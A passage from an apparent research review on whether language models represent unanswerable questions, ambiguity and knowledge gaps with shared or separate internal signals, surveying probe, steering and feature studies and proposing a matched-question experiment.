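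With $d = 4096$, $s = 2$ and 500 answers of each kind, the cosine is about 0.20. Each probe would be about 67 percent accurate, close to the average that Cohen and colleagues found for Llama. With 100 answers of each kind, the cosine falls to about 0.05. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer than 4,096 directions, so the effect should be weaker for them. Cohen and colleagues give neither the size of their training sets nor error bars. They argue that statistical errors are probably negligible because the study covers many models and datasets. However, each probe depends on the examples from one dataset.

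Sampling noise can't explain the poor transfer, though, because in this calculation each probe would be just as accurate on the other researcher's data as on its own. Transfer near chance is therefore better evidence of separate signals than the cosines are.

Even so, Cohen and colleagues measured transfer by accuracy, which depends on the probe's threshold for separating right answers from wrong ones. If the hidden states for maths problems lie in a different region from those for trivia, a trivia probe may label every maths answer wrong and still score right answers above wrong ones. This happened to Kamiński and colleagues, whose probes flagged nearly all maths problems and no SQuAD 2.0 questions. Ruling out this problem requires a ranking measure such as AUROC.

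### Transfer between formats

Srey and colleagues measured ranking. They grouped seven datasets by format: short answers, yes/no questions and multiple choice. They trained linear probes on 19 sets of measurements from the model while it answered, including the hidden state, attention patterns and token probabilities. For Qwen3-8B, four of them transferred as follows:

| What the probe reads | AUROC on a new dataset, same format | AUROC on a new dataset, different format |
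|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the answer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Share of attention paid to the question | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The hidden-state result supports a shared signal for facts. A probe trained on one set of short factual questions can rank answers to another quite well, even when the first set is general trivia and the second is science. Changing the format removes most of this ability. Hager and colleagues' ambiguity-trained probes averaged 0.55 after the answer, only slightly below the 0.60 that correctness-trained probes reach across formats here. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but format could account for much of the ambiguity-trained probes' failure.

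*Internal variance* survives the change of format best. It consists of three numbers: the entropy of the model's output and two measures of how much the hidden state varies between layers. One of these is

$$V = 1 - \frac{\|r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_L\|}{L+1}$$

where $r_l$ is the average hidden state at layer $l$ over the whole answer, rescaled to length 1, and $L$ is the number of layers. If the hidden state points the same way at every layer, $V$ is zero. The more its direction changes, the closer $V$ gets to one. With only three numbers to weigh, a probe has little opportunity to learn the wording or subject of its training questions.

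The method's success suggests that mistakes in different formats have something in common that a direction in one layer doesn't capture well. The evidence is limited, since the ranking of the methods changed substantially for Gemma 3 12B. Srey and colleagues also warn that the variance measures are unstable on their own. Probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite order. One of the three numbers is entropy, which doesn't separate the randomness of a coin flip from ignorance of someone's birthplace, so a measure that transfers well between kinds of mistake may still be poor at separating mistakes from unanswerable questions.

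Probes also transfer less reliably between factual topics in longer texts. Srey and colleagues split Qwen3-8B's descriptions of people, books, cities and other subjects into single claims. A hidden-state probe trained on 256 claims from biographies reached an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set. It reached only 0.65 on a second set of biographies and averaged 0.62 across eight new sets. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because another language model judged the claims and had reference texts only for the first set of biographies.

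In another experiment, they passed one model's claims through a second model and applied probes to the second model's internal states. These probes were often competitive with probes on the model that had written the claims, and occasionally better. The probes may respond to properties of the claim itself, such as how obscure its subject is. The two models may also lack the same facts, since both learned from similar text. Either way, probes can predict a model's mistakes without access to that model's own uncertainty.

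### Asking the model whether it can answer

A probe with no training data has no dataset to overfit. Chen and colleagues built such a method, *Internal Confidence*, by asking a model to say "Yes" or "No" to whether it could answer a question accurately. The model never has to write its reply. They calculate the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" directly from a hidden state $h$:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}) \cdot h}}$$

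Here $w_{\text{Yes}}$ and $w_{\text{No}}$ are the vectors the model uses to turn its last hidden state into scores for the two words. The formula is the same as a linear probe's, except that the direction comes from the model's vocabulary and needs no training.

Internal Confidence is a weighted average of this probability over layers and token positions, with the most weight on the last layer and last token. A layer one step from the last gets 37 percent as much weight, and a layer two steps away gets 2 percent. For each of three models, the table gives the AUROC for separating the questions the model answers correctly from the rest.

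| Dataset | Phi-3 3.8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.647 | 0.687 | 0.719 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.607 | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.539 | 0.657 | 0.668 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.612 | 0.556 | 0.560 |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine facts) | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.576 |

All the scores are above chance for both maths and facts, so one fixed direction gives a weak signal for both. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5, the best of eight methods that examine generated answers scored 0.781 but took 12 seconds per question, compared with 0.2 seconds for Internal Confidence.

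Labeling errors may hide part of the signal. For trivia and science questions, Chen and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer. Srey and colleagues tested a stricter version of this rule on 100 SciQ answers from another model. It agreed with a human annotator only 55 percent of the time, while a language model acting as judge agreed 94 percent of the time. Some of the "knowledge gaps" in such data are therefore probably correct answers worded differently from the reference.

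TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, gave the opposite result. At the last layer and token, the probability of "Yes" had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.43 for all three models, so the models tended to be more confident about the questions they got wrong. Chen and colleagues raised the AUROC to between 0.56 and 0.63 by using 100 labelled examples to find a better layer and position, usually in the middle of the network. When a probe is trained on wrong answers, a model that has learned a popular falsehood gets the same label as one that has learned nothing, even though the two may be in different states.

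Researchers could also use Internal Confidence to test unanswerable questions. A model should say "No" when asked whether it can name the result of an unseen coin flip, just as it should when asked about a birthplace it doesn't know. Chen and colleagues didn't try this, since they chose datasets with clear-cut answers and treated any remaining aleatoric uncertainty as negligible.

### Using a larger model as the answer key

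The probes described so far separate right answers from wrong ones. Ahdritz and colleagues instead trained probes to separate knowledge gaps from uncertainty that more knowledge wouldn't remove, while keeping total uncertainty about the same. They used ordinary text rather than questions. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is essentially one correct continuation, so an uncertain model is missing a fact. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, and even a perfect model should spread its probability over them.

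Nobody knows the true probabilities for the next word of an article. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth and labelled the tokens like this:

1. Run a small model and a large model on the same text and calculate the entropy of each one's next-token prediction.
2. Keep only the places where the small model's entropy is between 2 and 3 bits, so that it is always about equally unsure.
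3. Label a place "epistemic" if the large model's entropy is below 0.2 bits, since the large model evidently finds one continuation almost certain.
4. Label it "aleatoric" if the large model's entropy is within 0.1 bits of the small model's, and discard everything else.
5. Balance the two groups, both overall and for each preceding token, so that a probe can't rely on rules such as "anything may follow a full stop".

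The probe then reads only the small model's hidden state, usually from a middle layer, and predicts the label. The models came from LLaMA, an early Meta family, and Pythia, a family of open research models. For LLaMA, the training text consisted of Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the large model couldn't have memorised them. Ahdritz and colleagues then tested the Wikipedia probes on computer code, proceedings of the European Parliament and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. These are the AUROC scores:

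| Small and large model | Small model's entropy alone, Wikipedia | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, Parliament | Probe, Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Entropy alone was almost useless, as expected when all the examples have similar entropy. The probes separated the two groups very well, and for LLaMA a small neural network did no better than the probes. Retraining the small model's output layer to imitate the large model raised the entropy baseline only to between 0.63 and 0.75, so the hidden state contains much more information about which group an example belongs to than the output entropy does.

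The scores depend partly on leaving out intermediate cases. When Ahdritz and colleagues instead included all the tokens and split them at 1 bit of large-model entropy, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from about 85 percent to about 75 percent.

This experiment comes closest of all the probe experiments to separating the two kinds of uncertainty directly. It compares them in the same model, in the same type of text and at the same output entropy. SelfAware and AmbigNQ don't allow this comparison because their labels don't depend on what the model knows.

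The result rules out the strongest form of "same signal", in which the two kinds of uncertainty leave identical hidden states. It doesn't rule out a shared component. Suppose that every uncertain prediction shifts the ordinary hidden state $h_0$ by the same vector $u$, and that each kind adds something of its own:

$$h_{\text{epistemic}} = h_0 + u + a, \qquad h_{\text{aleatoric}} = h_0 + u + b$$

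The difference between them is $a - b$. The experiment compares only places where the model is equally unsure, so $u$ cancels out, and the probe would work just as well whether $u$ was large or zero. A detector trained on aleatoric uncertainty might still find knowledge gaps through $u$. Measuring $u$ would also require places where the model is confident.

### Copying a suggested answer

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty without training a probe, using an idea similar to iterative prompting. For each of the small model's most likely next tokens, they write a prompt containing the original text, that token, a marker for the start of a new document and the original text again. The model should copy the token with high confidence if it was uncertain because it lacked a fact, but stay uncertain if the text could continue in several ways. The score is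 the lowest entropy across these prompts.

They first checked that a language model can learn to behave this way by training a small one, with about 100 million parameters, on artificial questions whose answers were a single random bit. Half of the questions had a fixed answer, and the rest had an answer that changed at random each time. The first bit of each question indicated which kind it was. The trained model copied an answer from its prompt for the fixed questions, even when that answer was wrong, and ignored it for the random ones. This shows that copying can depend on the kind of uncertainty when the input explicitly labels it.

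With real text, the method reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the entropy of the original prediction. For LLaMA 30B, with the 65B model supplying the labels, it reached 0.61. It failed on Pythia, with scores of 0.53 and 0.54. The method also depended on the document marker. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.68 with the marker and 0.56 with nothing between the two copies. These results are some independent evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty differ, but only in one model family and with a particular prompt layout.

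### Where the larger model is a poor guide

The "epistemic" label is fairly reliable, as long as the large model hasn't memorised the passage. The "aleatoric" label can include gaps in knowledge too. If LLaMA 65B doesn't know where Ye Rongguang was born either, both models will be unsure, and the gap will count as aleatoric. The experiment can therefore identify only the gaps in the small model's knowledge that the large model doesn't share. Ahdritz and colleagues describe the aleatoric group as a catch-all that also includes mixtures of both kinds of uncertainty.

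The probe's own score puts a rough limit on this problem. Suppose that a share $q$ of the "aleatoric" group consists of facts missing from both models, and that a probe detects knowledge gaps perfectly but can't tell which of them the large model has filled. Its AUROC would be

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

A score of 0.94 would then mean that at most 12 percent of the group are shared gaps. If the share is larger, the probe must also predict which facts a larger model is likely to have learned, for example by detecting well-known subjects. That prediction would be useful, but it would be about the fact rather than the small model's uncertainty.

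A better large model would share fewer gaps with the small one, although replacing the 30B model with the 65B one made little difference. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that very capable models also cause problems, because they may have memorised more text and they detect regularities in wording that look like free choice to a reader. In both cases, the large model is confident about something other than a fact the small model lacks.

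The larger difficulty for the present question is that "aleatoric" means something different in running text than it does for an unanswerable question. The next word after "Vänern is" is uncertain because a writer could say many true things, whereas a coin-flip question asks for one definite fact that the reader can't know. Ahdritz and colleagues observed that the "epistemic" tokens tended to be names, dates or technical terms, so a probe could do well on Wikipedia by learning to recognise where such a word has to come next. That probe might group "The coin landed on" with the knowledge gaps, because it also calls for one of a few specific words. The transfer results make a rule specific to Wikipedia less likely, but code and parliamentary debates also contain places where only one continuation fits.

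Ahdritz and colleagues tried to get labels that didn't depend on a larger model. They used Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, to build pairs of prompts that use the same relation in opposite directions. "Stockholm is located in" has one expected answer, whereas "Sweden is home to" has many. They kept a reversed prompt only if it had at least five answers in the database. The attempt failed because the prompts weren't varied enough and the models often didn't respond as intended. It would also have needed a check on each model's answers, since a prompt with one correct answer reveals a knowledge gap only if the model gets it wrong.

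## What happens when the signals are changed inside the model

The probe that Ahdritz and colleagues trained separates two kinds of uncertainty very well, but the model itself may never make use of the difference. Steering and erasure test whether it does. For a single direction, they change the hidden state $h$ as follows:

$$\text{adding:}\quad h' = h + \alpha \hat{v} \qquad\qquad \text{removing:}\quad h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

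Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the hidden state the opposite way.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If adding a direction produces the behaviour, that doesn't show that a single direction controls it. In their experiments on two small models, one direction was enough to cause or prevent refusals of harmful requests. But when the prompt told the models to refuse everything, even five directions together didn't reliably control the refusals.

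Three groups have run such tests, one on unanswerable questions, one on ambiguous questions and one on unknown facts.

### Steering towards "unanswerable"

Lavi and colleagues worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma 3 12B, using questions that came with a passage. They computed one candidate direction for each layer $\ell$ and each token position $p$ between the end of the question and the start of the reply:

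$$v_{\ell,p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_{\ell,p}^{(j)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{\ell,p}^{(i)}$$

The first sum runs over $M$ unanswerable questions and the second over $N$ answerable ones. To choose among the candidates, they used a prompt that told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. Both models split that word into pieces, the first of which is "un". Lavi and colleagues added each candidate to the hidden state on $K$ validation questions and calculated the average log-odds that the reply would start with "un":

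$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{p_i(\text{un})}{1 - p_i(\text{un})}$$

They kept the highest-scoring candidate, which came from layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma.

To classify a new question, they measured how far its hidden state lay along the chosen direction and compared the result with a threshold. The table shows the results for Llama as F1 scores, averaged over the answerable and unanswerable classes and multiplied by 100. Random guessing would score about 50. Where there are two numbers, the first uses the threshold from the dataset that supplied the direction, and the second uses a threshold recalibrated on labelled questions from the test dataset. RepLiQA's questions are about invented documents, so models can't answer them from memory.

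| Direction from | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83 | 92 / 91 | 76 / 77 | 49 / 77 |
| RepLiQA | 81 / 81 | 96 | 76 / 78 | 52 / 75 |
| Natural Questions | 80 / 80 | 91 / 91 | 79 | 57 / 58 |
| MuSiQue | 51 / 83 | 65 / 91 | 57 / 77 | 77 |

Most of the failures involve MuSiQue, and recalibration fixes all but one of them. The direction usually still ranks the questions well, but the threshold is in the wrong place, much as it was with Kamiński and colleagues' probes. Some of the remaining errors come from mislabeled data. Lavi and colleagues judged that 26 of the 100 misclassified questions they examined had the wrong label.

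They also applied the directions to SelfAware, whose questions have no passages. F1 was 46 to 57 with the original thresholds and 71 to 79 after recalibration. On the false presuppositions in CREPE, F1 was only 59 to 62 even after recalibration. The SelfAware result is somewhat better evidence of a general signal than a result from a probe trained on SelfAware would be, because the directions came from passage-based questions, whose wording gives little indication of whether they can be answered.

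The same result suggests that the directions mostly don't respond to knowledge gaps, which SelfAware counts as answerable. If a model got 43 percent of the answerable questions right, as GPT-4 did, a perfect detector of questions it can't reliably answer would flag every unanswerable question and the other 57 percent of the answerable ones. The detector's F1, averaged over both classes, would be only about 60 on the full dataset, or 69 on an equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If Lavi and colleagues averaged F1 the same way, their directions scored higher because they classified more of the unknown facts as answerable. Knowledge gaps could still lie slightly closer to the unanswerable side than known facts do, since the recalibrated threshold was chosen to fit the labels.

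Steering had a large effect on how often the models abstained. With $\alpha$ at 2, the highest strength, they abstained on 96.8 percent of unanswerable questions and 95.2 percent of answerable ones, averaged across the datasets. With $\alpha$ at −2, those rates fell to 19.4 and 2.0 percent. But steering didn't make the models better at noticing missing information, because at full strength they abstained almost as often when the passage contained the answer as when it didn't.

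The negative setting, which Lavi and colleagues describe as ablating the direction, subtracts a fixed amount of it instead of removing it entirely. This makes the setting only a rough test of whether abstention depends on the direction. They also measured these effects on validation questions, the kind of data they had used to choose the direction.

Lavi and colleagues steered models only on questions that came with a passage, so they didn't test steering on questions a model had to answer from memory. Even MuSiQue's question about where Ye Rongguang was born comes with a passage that gives the answer.

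### Steering towards ambiguity

Zhang and colleagues, whose probe could identify ambiguous questions from Llama's middle layers, also tested how many neurons the probe needed. A neuron here is a single number in the hidden state. They ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe, added random noise to the top few, and looked for the set that reduced the probe's accuracy most sharply when disturbed. This set contained one neuron in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and three in Llama 3.1 8B. They found the same neurons with AmbigQA and with SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on an unstated time or place.

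They then built a steering vector from 100 clear questions and 100 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained. They counted asking for clarification as abstaining. They tested the vector on 500 ambiguous questions per dataset that the model had originally answered directly, so the abstention rate without steering was zero. In each cell of the table, the first number is for AmbigQA and the second is for SituatedQA.

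| Model | Neurons | Accuracy of a probe on those neurons (%) | Accuracy of a probe on the full hidden state (%) | Abstention after steering those neurons (%) | Abstention after steering the full hidden state (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 90 / 92 | 93 / 94 | 18 / 24 | 69 / 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 89 / 94 | 91 / 95 | 52 / 50 | 63 / 93 |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 92 / 97 | 95 / 97 | 13 / 12 | 54 / 57 |

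Steering the same neurons in reverse made the models answer 17 to 56 percent of the ambiguous questions on which they had previously abstained.

Changing three numbers can make Llama abstain on half of these questions. However, the steering vector mixes ambiguity with abstention, because the first group of questions was ambiguous and led to abstention, while the second was clear and led to answers. A vector that represented only the tendency to abstain would also produce these results. Zhang and colleagues could have separated the two by comparing ambiguous questions on which the model abstained with ones it answered.

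The neurons may also be measuring the length of the question, because the probe reads an average over all its tokens. Language models often have a few neurons with a huge value at the first token of a text and small values everywhere else. If that value is $M$ and the question has $T$ tokens, the average is roughly

$$\bar{h}_i \approx \frac{M}{T}$$

With $M = 300$, a question of 10 tokens gives 30, while a clearer rewrite of 15 tokens gives 20. A single neuron of this kind could separate short ambiguous questions from their longer rewrites on both datasets and from the first few layers onwards, which is the pattern Zhang and colleagues found. The neurons they studied may not work this way, but they report no control for length.

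The same problem affects their only test on ordinary factual questions. The classifiers labeled 89 to 98 percent of 1,000 TriviaQA questions unambiguous. Models of this size get many TriviaQA questions wrong, so if knowledge gaps produced the same signal, the classifiers should probably have labeled more of the questions ambiguous. But trivia questions tend to be long and detailed, and a classifier that detected only length would label them unambiguous whether or not the model knew the answers.

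The steered replies don't always mention ambiguity. After steering, Mistral replied that the answer depends on the context when asked who had won the most World Cups. When asked for the current prime minister of Iraq, Gemma replied that it had no access to real-time information, which sounds more like a gap in its knowledge than a question with several readings. The language model used to judge the replies accepted both as abstentions, so the percentages don't show how often steering made a model respond specifically to ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues didn't test steering on clear questions about facts the models didn't know.

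### Steering the recognition of names

The evidence on knowledge gaps comes from questions about unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the names in between.

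They then searched the features of sparse autoencoders for ones that were active mainly on unknown names. For each feature, they calculated a separation score:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

Each $f$ is the share of names in that group on which the feature is active. For each feature, they took the lowest score across the four types of name, then picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. The chosen feature therefore had to work for films as well as players. In Gemma 2 2B, this feature is active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and on "20 Angry Men", a misspelt version of a real film title. They found a feature for known names in the same way.

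Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. The model also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. Editing the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-name direction sharply reduced refusals. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

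This evidence is stronger than that from the other two studies. Ferrando and colleagues chose the features according to which names activated them, without looking at refusals, and found them in the base model, before its training as a chat assistant. They also tested adding and removing the features. However, their changes were very large, about twice the normal length of the hidden state, which may push a model into states that it never reaches by itself.

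The unknown-name feature also affects how the model recalls facts. Some *attention heads*, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, copy facts about a name to the position where the answer begins. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature, these heads paid less attention to the name.

But knowledge gaps also occur with familiar names. A model may recognise a chess grandmaster's name and still be unable to give his birthplace. The coin-flip question contains no name, so the unknown-name feature should not activate. If a model declines to guess how the coin landed, the refusal would need another cause. This remains a prediction, because Ferrando and colleagues didn't test ambiguous or unanswerable questions.

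They also found a more general feature in the older chat model Gemma 2B. They left out questions that the model refused and looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one, measured in the hidden state just before the answer, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is most active on statements that, for example, the cause of a fire is still under investigation or a patient's condition was not disclosed.

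The same feature is active when the text mentions the unknown cause of the fire and when the model is about to get a fact wrong. Of all the results from these studies, this comes closest to a shared signal. The fire's cause is a settled fact that the reader can't know, like the result of a coin toss after the coin has landed. However, the feature may represent the idea of something being unknown, which news reports often mention, instead of the model's own uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues report no steering test of this feature in the main study, so it is unclear whether the model uses it.

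### When declining is the default

In 2025, researchers traced what determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about people. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, and familiar names suppress them.

The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it replied that it had no definitive record of such a person. The researchers then strengthened the features for familiar names in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened the features for known answers in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Those words would suit an unanswerable or ambiguous question, but the researchers had changed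 only features that mark a known answer.

The "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant corrects a false premise or says that it lacks information, so responses to quite different problems involve the same features. If the default works this way in general, the model could abstain on both the coin flip and the unknown birthplace simply because neither question activates a known answer. The question about the capital of Georgia would activate two known answers, and the model would give one of them. This fits the finding that models often answer ambiguous questions confidently.

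The evidence covers only a few prompts in one model, and the explanation is incomplete. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers didn't trace the circuit on questions about coin flips or on ambiguous questions.

### One signal, or several that lead to the same reply

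These results have two possible explanations. Unanswerable questions and knowledge gaps may raise one general uncertainty signal, which then causes the model to abstain. Or the model may have separate signals, such as one for passages that lack the answer and one for unfamiliar names, which all feed one abstention mechanism. Directly triggering abstention inside the model would not show whether it has one uncertainty signal or several.

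Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for the second reading in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They calculated refusal directions for eleven categories of prompts by comparing average hidden states for prompts that a model should decline with those for benign prompts. The relevant categories here are incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests, the last of which ask for something beyond the model's abilities.

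In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of the eleven directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. These values are hard to interpret. Each direction came from only 32 prompts of each kind, and small samples push cosines towards zero, but most of the directions used the same benign prompts, which pushes cosines up.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the models answered the same 200 prompts. In each cell, the first number is the refusal rate on prompts the model should decline, and the second is the refusal rate on benign prompts. The researchers chose the prompts so that both rates were 50 percent without steering.

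| Direction added | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |
| Indeterminate requests | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 |
| Unsupported requests | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Harmful requests | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |

The directions had almost the same effect, except the one for incomplete requests, which did little in Llama and nothing in Qwen. Even the direction for harmful requests, which has no obvious connection with uncertainty, made the models refuse nearly everything. So a direction can raise abstention without representing uncertainty.

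The directions did affect how the models refused. Steering towards incomplete requests made the models briefly express confusion, while steering towards indeterminate or unsupported requests produced replies about what is impossible. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders and found a small set of features common to many kinds of refusal and a larger set that appeared in only one or a few kinds.

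Removing the directions gave a different result from adding them. Removing the direction for incomplete, indeterminate or unsupported requests stopped at most 22 percent of refusals, and often fewer than 3 percent. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all eleven categories stopped 70 to 87 percent. One would expect this if refusals share a mechanism that can receive input from several sources.

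None of the eleven categories consists of clear questions about facts the model never learned, so the study doesn't show whether knowledge gaps act through the same mechanism. Joad and colleagues read the hidden state just before the reply, when it may already reflect a coming refusal. The reasons for refusing might be easier to tell apart at earlier layers or tokens.

### Why the choice of direction matters

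The method that Lavi and colleagues used to choose their direction makes it likely to capture the abstention mechanism. For small changes, the log-odds of a reply beginning with "un" depend on the hidden state approximately like this:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{un})}{1-p(\text{un})} \approx c + g \cdot h$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $g$ is the direction that raises the probability of "un" fastest. Adding a candidate $v$ changes the log-odds by $g \cdot v$. This number measures how strongly the candidate pushes the model towards the word "unanswerable", not how accurately it separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

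Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first represents the answer being missing from the passage, and the second represents a tendency to abstain. Let $g = (0.2, 1)$. One candidate, $(1, 0)$, represents only the missing answer, and another, $(0.6, 0.8)$, mixes the two.

| Candidate | Share that records the missing answer | Effect on the log-odds of "un" |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | All of it | 0.20 |
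| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | Part of it | 0.92 |

The selection method picks the mixed candidate by a wide margin. Every candidate is a difference between unanswerable and answerable questions, so the selected one can still be a good classifier, as the F1 scores confirm. But part of its success may come from detecting that the model is about to reply "unanswerable". The good scores on SelfAware are also consistent with this explanation, if philosophical questions and questions about the future make the model more likely to abstain.

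Testing each direction on the other kind of question wouldn't show whether the model has one uncertainty signal or separate ones. Suppose someone adds Lavi and colleagues' direction while the model processes a question about Ye Rongguang's birthplace, and the model starts to abstain. The direction may have raised a shared uncertainty signal, or the signals may be separate and the direction may have activated the abstention mechanism directly. In the numerical example, adding $(0.6, 0.8)$ has the same effect in both cases, and even $(1, 0)$ would have a large effect at high enough strength.

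Removing the direction is more informative, but only if researchers know what they removed. Abstention on both kinds of question would fall whether they removed a shared uncertainty signal or a shared abstention mechanism. The erasure experiment on Flan-UL2 has the same problem.

It seems more likely that separate signals feed a common abstention mechanism. The unknown-name features respond to unfamiliar names, which a coin-flip question doesn't contain, and directions for different kinds of refusal have much the same effect when researchers add them. Both readings could be partly true, though. The feature in Gemma 2B that predicts errors and responds to undisclosed facts might be a general uncertainty signal that works alongside more specific ones.

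The difference matters when training a detector on coin flips. If the detector learns to recognise the abstention mechanism, it will find knowledge gaps only where the model already tends to decline. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known paper that he didn't write. Features for familiar names had suppressed the "can't answer" features. When researchers weakened the familiar-name features enough, the model declined to answer. A detector that measured the tendency to decline would probably have missed the original mistake.

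## An experiment that would separate the two signals

To test this fairly, researchers would ask one model both clear and ambiguous questions, about facts it has learned and facts it hasn't, keeping the subject and format the same. No experiment described so far covers all four combinations. When Hager and colleagues applied a probe trained on ambiguous questions to hard ones, the subject, the format and the meaning of the labels changed too.

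The design below is a proposal. It combines published methods with some new steps, and three existing datasets come close to what it needs.

The 539 question sets in *Why Don't You Know?* contain matched clear and ambiguous questions. GPT-5 rewrote each question to have only one answer, and annotators checked that answer with a Google search. GPT-5 then removed a key detail, usually by replacing a name with something vaguer. The dataset doesn't record whether a model has learned the possible answers to the ambiguous version. The paper's tests used token probabilities, sampled answers and stated confidence, but not hidden states.

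Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, do check this kind of knowledge. They separate *world ambiguity*, the number of correct answers a question allows, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers a particular model can give. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film, but a model that has learned about only one of the films can give only one answer. They test what a model knows by asking it each clarified version of the question and checking whether it reliably gives the right answer.

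The labels depend heavily on this distinction. When Tang and colleagues labelled questions by model ambiguity, most of the existing ambiguity scores they tested performed close to guessing. They also found that AmbigQA's annotations are often incomplete or noisy, so they curated a cleaner set of only 100 questions.

*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) sorts questions by what helps the model. For example, it labels some questions ambiguous because a model fails on them but succeeds after a clarification. The proposed experiment uses clarification as a test, so also using it to label questions as ambiguous would be circular.

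| Step | Closest published version | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Pair clear questions with ambiguous ones | *Why Don't You Know?* | Both versions have the same length and similar detail |
| Check what the model knows | Tang and colleagues | Consistent wrong answers form a separate group |
| Test a probe on the other kind of question | Hager and colleagues, from ambiguity to missing knowledge | Transfer in both directions, within one set of questions |
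| Erase a signal | Slobodkin and colleagues, for unanswerable questions | Retraining the probe for the other signal |
| Fix the problem and measure again | *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, with sampled answers | Hidden states, and a placebo sentence |

### One question in all four cells

Disney made both Jungle Book films, so changing one word is enough to make the question clear or ambiguous:

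| Question | Model that knows both answers | Model that knows neither |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film The Jungle Book?" | No uncertainty | Knowledge gap |
| Ambiguous: "Who voiced the snake in the Disney film The Jungle Book?" | Ambiguity only | Ambiguity and a knowledge gap |

The same question might belong in the first column for a large model and in the second for a small one, because the large model may know a fact that the small one doesn't. Within a single model, the two columns must contain different questions, so known and unknown facts are harder to match than clear and ambiguous wording.

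Both versions have eleven words, so a probe can't separate them by length, as those that Zhang and colleagues trained may have done.

The edit leaves another clue, however, because a probe can learn that a year means "clear" if every clear question contains one. Some ambiguous questions should therefore include a year that doesn't resolve the ambiguity, such as 1894, when the book came out. Some clear questions should also use the ambiguous wording, such as "Who voiced the snake in the Disney film Robin Hood?", which has only one answer, Terry-Thomas.

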